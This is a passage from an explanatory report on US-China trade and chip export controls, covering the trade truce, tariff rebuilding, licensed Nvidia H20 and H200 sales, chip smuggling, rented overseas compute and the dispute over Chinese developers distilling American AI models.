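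| US "fentanyl" tariff | The US cuts it from 20% to 10% | No longer exists, after the Supreme Court ruling |
| US "reciprocal" tariff | The US keeps 10% and suspends the rest | No longer exists, after the same ruling |
| Chinese retaliatory tariffs | China suspends those announced since March 2025 | China keeps a 10% tariff and suspends another 24% |
| Soybeans | China buys at least 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028 | On course in September, according to Bessent |

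The fentanyl tariff was a penalty for China's alleged failure to stop the supply of chemicals used to make the drug, and China promised new limits on those chemicals in return for the tariff cut. It also agreed to let shipments of Nexperia's chips resume and to end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States suspended port fees on Chinese ships.

The White House was too optimistic when it called the general licences "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". A year later, the April 2025 controls were still in force, and rare-earth shipments were far below their earlier level. China has kept its soybean promise better, perhaps because it is much easier to count tonnes of soybeans than to prove that an official is delaying a licence.

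### The three summits and the November deadline

The suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026, when the Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically. Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September after meeting He Lifeng, just before Xi's visit to Washington. The aim was to see whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also complained that China was behind on a separate pledge to buy other farm products.

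Both governments then had to put the extension into law. BIS acted first, extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported on 7 November. The United States also extended its suspension of measures against Chinese shipping. China put the extension into law on 9 November, a day before the deadline.

The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) describes Chinese waivers covering tariffs, critical minerals, port fees and measures against more than two dozen American companies. China's tariff commission said it had noticed that the United States meant to replace the tariffs US courts had struck down, and warned that it would adjust its own countermeasures "in light of developments".

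On ordinary trade, the 2026 summits have produced the Board of Trade and a few deals. In Washington in September, the two sides proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, including roughly $17 billion of American farm products. They also agreed on an agricultural working group and on Chinese purchases of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

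The proposed tariff cuts would cover $30 billion of Chinese goods, only around 7 percent of the roughly $439 billion the United States imported from China in 2024. Cuts on the same value of American goods would cover about a fifth of US exports to China, which totaled about $143 billion that year. The plan was still not final in early November.

Ng reported that the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, six days before the Shenzhen summit. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

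### Rebuilding the tariffs

The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs removed the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs, which were much of what the United States had bargained with in Busan. The United States could no longer threaten to restore the higher reciprocal rate when the truce ended, but the Affiliates Rule would still return automatically.

The administration has been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws ever since. The Court of International Trade ruled the temporary 10 percent duty unlawful in May. A 12.5 percent duty over alleged forced labour followed in July. It rests on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which was also the basis of the 2018 tariffs on China. Section 301 requires an investigation first, which makes it slower to use than the emergency powers law behind the 2025 tariffs but probably easier to defend in court.

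A second set of investigations, into what the administration calls structural excess capacity, had begun on 11 March. The administration alleges that governments use subsidies and industrial planning to keep factories producing more than buyers demand. According to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), trade lawyers had expected the investigations since the Supreme Court ruling.

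On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen summit, USTR (2026) found against 14 economies and proposed tariffs on all of them. Most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20 percent. That rate includes the forced-labour duty, so the increase would be 7.5 percentage points, calculated from Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Some goods would face 10 percent, and the $30 billion of Chinese goods on the Board of Trade's list would be exempt.

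The 2018 tariffs apply in addition to these. The table shows the duties on a $1,000 Chinese machine that has been subject to a 25 percent tariff since 2018, excluding any duties specific to its industry.

| Period | Tariffs | Total | Customs bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before the Busan deal took effect | 25% + 20% fentanyl + 10% reciprocal | 55% | $550 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 25% + 10% fentanyl + 10% reciprocal | 45% | $450 |
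| Under the temporary duty of 2026 | 25% + 10% | 35% | $350 |
| Since July 2026 | 25% + 12.5% forced labour | 37.5% | $375 |
| Proposed in November 2026 | 25% + 20% (including forced labour) | 45% | $450 |
| If the US doubles the new rate | 25% + 40% | 65% | $650 |

The proposal would therefore restore the tariff level of the Busan deal. Beijing had earlier called this level consistent with the truce, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026). Stephen Brown of Capital Economics similarly said in MPR News' *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back* (2026) that the new tariffs, taken as a whole, broadly replace the forced-labour duties.

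The threat to raise the tariff above 20 percent is new. USTR called 20 percent an "agreement rate" that could rise depending on the talks, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). MPR News reported that it could double to 40 percent if the United States finds China "not engaging adequately". *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) gives a different condition, that Beijing fails to honour the Busan agreement. The difference matters because China could keep every promise it made in Busan and still disappoint American negotiators who want a bigger deal.

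The rates suggest that USTR set them with negotiations in mind. China's rate matches the truce, while Vietnam's would fall from 35 to 20 percent and India's from 25 to 17 if they signed trade agreements, even though signing would not by itself close any surplus factories. Econbrowser also questions USTR's premise that factories running at less than about 80 percent of capacity are a sign of excess supply, and traces that benchmark to studies of the steel industry.

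China's foreign ministry called overcapacity a "false premise". Its commerce ministry said that the investigation broke World Trade Organization rules and that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). In Ma's *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts interpreted the tariffs as a signal that the administration still had leverage after its defeats in court and in the midterm elections.

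None of the November tariffs had taken effect by early December. People who want to speak at the hearings must apply by 5 January 2027, five days before the truce ends. If the governments do not extend it, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls return, and Chinese tariffs on American goods rise by 24 percentage points.

### Should security rules be part of the bargain?

In negotiations, linkage means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another. Supporters of linking export controls to trade argue that it reflects how the two countries hurt each other. In 2025, China answered a security rule with mineral controls, regardless of whether American officials wanted to keep the subjects apart. A deal that suspends both measures gives each government something to lose if it escalates again. It also gives the United States time to build the refineries and stockpiles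 it needs before it can tighten chip controls without risking its car factories.

Opponents, including China hawks in both parties in Congress, reply that a security rule should depend on the security risk. If listed companies were using subsidiaries to evade the Entity List in September 2025, they could still do so in November. Opponents also argue that suspending the rule showed Beijing it can use new mineral controls to remove an American restriction, which gives it a strong reason to do so again. In their view, bargaining over US export controls also makes them less credible to allies, whom Washington asks to give up sales to China for the sake of security.

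Some Chinese commentators also dislike linkage, but for the opposite reason. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. They suspect that the United States creates controls so that it can win concessions for removing them.

Relations have been reasonably stable under the truce. The two countries went through two serious rounds of escalation in the six months before Busan and none on that scale in the 13 months since, despite the Supreme Court ruling and the new American tariffs in July. Linkage may not be the only reason, because fear of another magnet shortage would have encouraged caution even without a deal. The calm is also provisional, since the governments first agreed to a one-year truce and then to only two months, which China Briefing's *Xi-Trump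 Meeting in Washington* (2026) described as "short-lived clarity for businesses".

The opponents are right that the United States traded away a security rule when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. BIS did not claim that the risk had fallen. Its Federal Register notice said only that it would keep evaluating American interests concerning the affiliates. A year later, the United States extended the deal.

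It is less clear how much security the United States gave up by suspending the Affiliates Rule. The rule was six weeks old when the suspension began, so American law went back to where it had been in September. Sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies still needed a licence under a separate requirement, so the suspension did not free Alibaba's subsidiaries to buy H100s. It mattered more for other controlled goods, such as tools and parts for chip factories, that a listed company might obtain through an unlisted subsidiary. The White House's list of American promises in Busan did not mention the limits on chip performance. The administration's later approvals of Nvidia sales to China are better evidence for the opponents, because they loosened controls on AI chips themselves.

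In Busan, the governments mostly traded concessions on measures they had introduced that same year and left the older chip controls in place. This limits the damage to existing security policy, but it gives a government that expects a summit a reason to announce a new restriction beforehand, so that it has something to suspend. Until then, the restriction can hurt companies, as happened to Nexperia's customers.

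The rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres is the strongest evidence against the view that Beijing has secured American restraint. BIS issued it on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes. The United States tightened a control that mattered to Chinese AI companies while the truce was in force, and the summit still went ahead. China had renewed its mineral waivers a week earlier, so Beijing would have had to reverse a recent decision to use them in retaliation, whether or not Washington planned the timing.

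Washington could still use the rule as leverage in trade talks, because officials decide case by case how freely to grant licences under it. The rule's February deadline for existing data centres falls five weeks after the truce is due to end. If the two governments extend the truce in January and BIS softens the rule soon afterwards without a security reason, opponents of linking chip controls to trade will have a much stronger case. If the rule remains unchanged after a deal, that will be good evidence that Washington can bargain over trade without giving up its chip controls.

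## The H20 and H200 chips: a security control becomes a source of revenue

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then made it possible to sell China the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful. The Chinese government had complained about the chip controls for years, but when the United States relaxed them, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

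### A chip designed around the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip's TPP is 2,368. For a chip of its density, even the lighter notification procedure began at 2,400, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without telling BIS. Nvidia stayed under the limit by reducing the chip's computing power, but kept the memory fast because BIS had set no limit on memory speed.

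| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Memory speed, or bandwidth, matters because a model produces text one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second, so it can give a single user at most about 57 tokens a second. The limit is 48 for the H100 and about 69 for the H200. The H20's processor could handle some 2,100 tokens a second, so it is idle most of the time, waiting for data.

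Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 206. Training uses very large batches of text, so computing power is usually the limit. Training Llama 3.1 would take well over a year on H20s, compared with ten weeks on the same number of H100s.

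The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training a frontier model but a good one for running it. Its value grew as developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory speed took more than three years to double. Memory is thus becoming a tighter constraint, and TPP alone a worse guide to what a chip can do.

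### The H20: blocked, then sold for a share

On 9 April 2025, in the week that US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. Officials said they were worried about Chinese supercomputers.

Nvidia had made its H20s for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better chips. It first warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders already placed with suppliers, then recorded a charge of $4.5 billion after finding other uses for some of the parts. That quarter, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the license requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion afterward.

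Officials justified the control on security grounds in April, but in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the administration had made the sales part of its deal with China over rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD, its main American rival, do the same for a comparable chip. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down.

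The legal basis was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for export licences. The administration could call the payment voluntary, but a company that needs a licence to sell is not in a strong position to refuse. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue, but the government had published no regulation requiring it.

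The Chinese government then removed most of the revenue. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. The accusation had some plausibility because members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, particularly for government work, and in September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

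Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025. Fifteen percent of that would be $7.5 million.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. BIS put the policy into the regulations on 15 January 2026.

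The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the case-by-case review of sales to China. The rule names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200, and the MI325X falls just under the TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose the limit with the MI325X in mind. BIS also capped memory speed this time.

An exporter has to certify that it meets a list of conditions:

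- Supply. The sales must not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.

- Volume. The computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use at home.

- Testing. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

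- Customers. The buyer may not be a military or military-intelligence user or be on the Entity List, and may not give such users remote access. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures the site, and must list remote users from China and seven other countries.

- Models. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

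The volume cap is loose because it counts all US sales since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to US customers over two years, it could send half a million to China at once, even if those customers had since switched to newer chips. The cap keeps China behind the United States in the number of H200s but does little to limit how fast China gets them.

The condition on models would be very strict if BIS enforced it literally. Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes open-weight models, would need permission to publish a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS would struggle to check this, since it can't tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it.

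BIS also left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba could therefore get H200s more easily in Hangzhou than in Singapore. This has some logic, because when officials grant a licence for a named site in China, they at least know where the chips are.

### How the government collects 25 percent

The government collects the 25 percent charge as an import tariff. The rule does not mention the charge, which Trump imposed in a proclamation he signed on 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security.

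TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. But the January rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and a shipment sent straight from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The laboratory tests must also take place in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips, pay a 25 percent tariff, have them tested and then export them. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China.

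The tariff is on firmer legal ground than the H20 arrangement, because Congress has given the president power to tax imports and the tariff formally applies before any export takes place. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, since the government requires the chips to pass through the United States and exempts most chips that stay there. The companies best placed to sue want the licences, so they are unlikely to do so.

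Using Section 232 also puts the government in the odd position of taxing imports of the chips as a threat to national security while licensing their sale to China on the ground that those sales do not threaten it.

Defenders of the charge can say that it raises the cost of computing in China and gives taxpayers a share of a profit that exists only because the government restricts the trade. Critics reply that a fee makes sense for a harm that money can repair, but that an H200 that would help the Chinese military would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid the tariff. The charge also gives officials a financial reason to approve sales, though so far a small one. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for China in the quarter to October 2026. Even if customs valued the chips at their full sale price, a 25 percent charge on those sales would raise $600 million, less than the federal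 government spends in an hour.

### How many chips China got

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures combine Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the volume cap, delivering all 3.4 million would have required US sales of at least 6.8 million of the two products.

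Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the car maker BYD for 4,000. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, but Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

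Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, reported that the House records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that a "very small quantity" had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

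By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which had introduced its own case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so H200 shipments required approval from both governments. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, to leave room in the market there for Chinese chipmakers.

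Hong Kong was the obvious place to put the H200 chips because US export rules treat it as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as separate. But it lacks the electricity to run that many chips, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware), so chips stored there are closer to a stockpile than to working computing capacity.

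On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

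Those two figures are inconsistent. Revenue of $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, roughly the range in press reports, that revenue would correspond to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate from Hong Kong may be wrong. The revenue figure is more reliable, because companies face penalties under securities law for misstating their sales. Tens of thousands of the chips were probably in use on the mainland, since Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

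The licences still appeared to be valid in early December. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping despite its approvals, and on 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", as Huamani and Rugaber reported. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats withdrawing H200 licences as something Washington might do in future. The halt therefore seems to have been Nvidia's decision. It came five days after Huang resigned, and his return on 23 November makes Nvidia more likely to resume shipping.

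### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales first argue that an American company could spend the revenue on research, and that the money would otherwise help Huawei improve its chips. Huang has put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

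The revenue matters less to Nvidia than that figure suggests. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a quarter when its reported data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, so China's share was about 2 percent. Data-centre sales had more than doubled in a year, and licensed chips contributed very little to that growth. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August the company was not counting on any data-centre revenue from China.

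A better argument for selling the chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from, and the United States can still threaten to cut off their supply. Rhodium Group describes supporters of this view as arguing that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips.

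Opponents of the sales care most about computing power. The approved chips amount to 55 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, under the new policy, the performance gap between the chips the United States restricts and those it lets China have falls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That drop matches the step up from the H20 to the H200. The gap will widen again as Nvidia delivers its newest generation, Vera Rubin, which has begun shipping.

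Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls add that the next few years are unusually important because AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and a country ahead in compute at that point could gain a lasting lead. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise total American compute in 2027 from 6 to 12 times China's. But that scenario also assumes an end to smuggling and unregulated remote access, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the H200 licences.

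Opponents also object to the buyers. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as companies with ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers joined that list only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on the list also does not by itself make a company a military user under the January rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk", at the hearing recorded in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

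Much of the disagreement is over whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Chinese developers would otherwise have bought from Huawei, each sale takes a customer from Huawei and adds less to China's computing power. If they are short of chips of every kind, Huawei sells all it can make anyway, and each H200 is extra capacity.

Beijing's reluctance to let in chips that Chinese companies want is evidence that replacement is at least partly real, since a government with no fear for its own chipmakers would have little reason to hold them back. But it also weakens the argument from dependence, because American licences cannot stop the Chinese government from letting in enough H200s to fill the most serious gaps and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

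## Smuggled chips, rented compute and copied outputs

Chinese developers could use American technology without waiting for licences. Some used smuggled chips, others rented chips abroad, and American labs accuse several of distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American models. Smuggling is a crime under US law. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026. Distillation usually breaks the American company's terms of service, but whether it breaks any law is unsettled.

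### Smuggled chips

A smuggler needs a company outside China that can order chips without attracting attention. That company tells the seller it will use them itself, then passes them on, often through another country and with false paperwork. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check where chips go after a sale, but don't provide a way to do it.

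Estimates of the trade vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, nearly nine times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The researchers relied largely on public evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

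At least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, according to the Financial Times, which used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. At about $35,000 per chip, that is roughly 29,000 chips, or an annual rate of about 115,000. The annual rate is close to the think tank's median, although the two figures cover different years and the newspaper counted only chips it could trace.

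Prosecutors have proved much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export. Trump cleared H200 sales to China on the day of the announcement.

In the largest case, which has not been proved, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also say the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Super Micro was not a defendant.

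The Department of Justice (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, involving alleged shipments worth billions of dollars. It also reports an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden years, but that figure covers all kinds of export control cases.

In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the chips would have had to be smuggled. The official would not say how the government got this information.

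### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, began as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded it in 2023, that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Much of the published evidence about Megaspeed concerns whether it rented chips located outside China to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Whether it sent chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence, is a separate question.

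The main customer in that evidence is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes agreements with Apex for Blackwell systems and computing capacity running through 2028.

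The sums in press reports measure different things and partly overlap, so they should not be added. The table also draws on AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, and Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (2026).

| Amount | What it measures | Basis |
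| --- | --- | --- |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked deals in 2024 and 2025 | Internal records seen by Reuters |
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia equipment that Megaspeed bought | Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian trade records |
| $4.2 billion | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies | A source who spoke to Reuters |
| $3.6 billion | Apex's deposits | Internal records seen by Reuters |
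| $804 million | An order for Blackwell-generation systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker | Internal records seen by Reuters |

The $4.6 billion is the best basis for estimating how many chips Megaspeed had. At $40,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server, it would have bought about 115,000 chips.

The evidence that chips went to China is weaker. Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is correct, somebody broke the export controls, but it does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs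 as China advances domestic alternatives*).

Investigators are also looking at who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, it would have needed licences to buy the chips even if they never left Malaysia.

On 23 November 2026 BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex. They now need a licence to receive any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved any.

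Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Nothing known about the rentals contradicts that denial. Liang also reports that a Megaspeed subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex as security under a 2024 agreement. Lenders often ask for such pledges, but Apex would probably have needed an export licence to take the chips if its partner had defaulted.

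Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop chip sales. BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend such listings to foreign-made goods, such as Nvidia's AI chips. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover AI chips made abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS had also just extended its chip licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the missing footnote may make little difference for these seven companies.

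### Rented compute

A developer does not need to be near the chips it uses, because its engineers can send instructions and download the results over a network. Llama 3.1's training text would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on three large hard drives. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, is about 810 gigabytes and would take around two hours to download over an ordinary one-gigabit line.

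Moving data is much easier than moving thousands of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model in a data centre there.

Renting spares a developer from buying the hardware, but the owner of the data centre can cut the developer off, and a government can order the owner to do so. Chinese law also limits the transfer of personal data abroad, which makes foreign data centres less suitable for work that uses Chinese customers' records.

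The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek trained mostly in China on chips it had stockpiled. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Each sale in the chain that supplied them appeared to be legal.

Moonshot depended on renting compute abroad more than most. Data centres outside China provided the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips and were vital to training its Kimi K3 model, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI*. Renting became more popular after smuggling became harder about a year ago. Enforcement against smuggling thus appears to have shifted some of the demand to renting.

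Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. The best evidence of scale is the billions of dollars that Apex paid in advance.

BIS's new rule on remote access is already affecting deals. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million agreement for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. At $3.50 per chip per hour, that money would rent about 4,900 chips for a year, nearly 15 times the number of B200s a data centre can provide without a licence.

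Tao reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The ministry has a point, because the chips would be in Indonesia or Malaysia and neither the buyer nor the seller need be American. The United States replies that banning chip sales to a developer achieves little if the developer can rent the same chips abroad.

### What distillation copies

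In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model produces text by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 60 percent, "so" 35 percent and everything else 5 percent. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student to match all of these probabilities, by reducing the sum

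loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w and q(w) is the student's. The student learns that "so" was nearly as good. An outside customer generally receives only the finished text. If that contains "therefore", the student trains on that token alone and the loss is just −log q("therefore"). Outsiders therefore learn less from each answer and need more of them.

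They can still learn a lot from a strong model, which can supply worked solutions, examples of how to use software tools, and grades for the student model's own answers. In DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47 percent after large-scale trial-and-error training of its own. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for the distillation.

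The student does not get the teacher's parameters, its training code or the chips to run it. The student also needs to be a capable model already. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that weak models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its factual accuracy. The two results are consistent if distillation mostly draws out and sharpens abilities that earlier training has laid the groundwork for. Distillation can save a developer much of the work of the later stages of training, but not the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

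### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models, and that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

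| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

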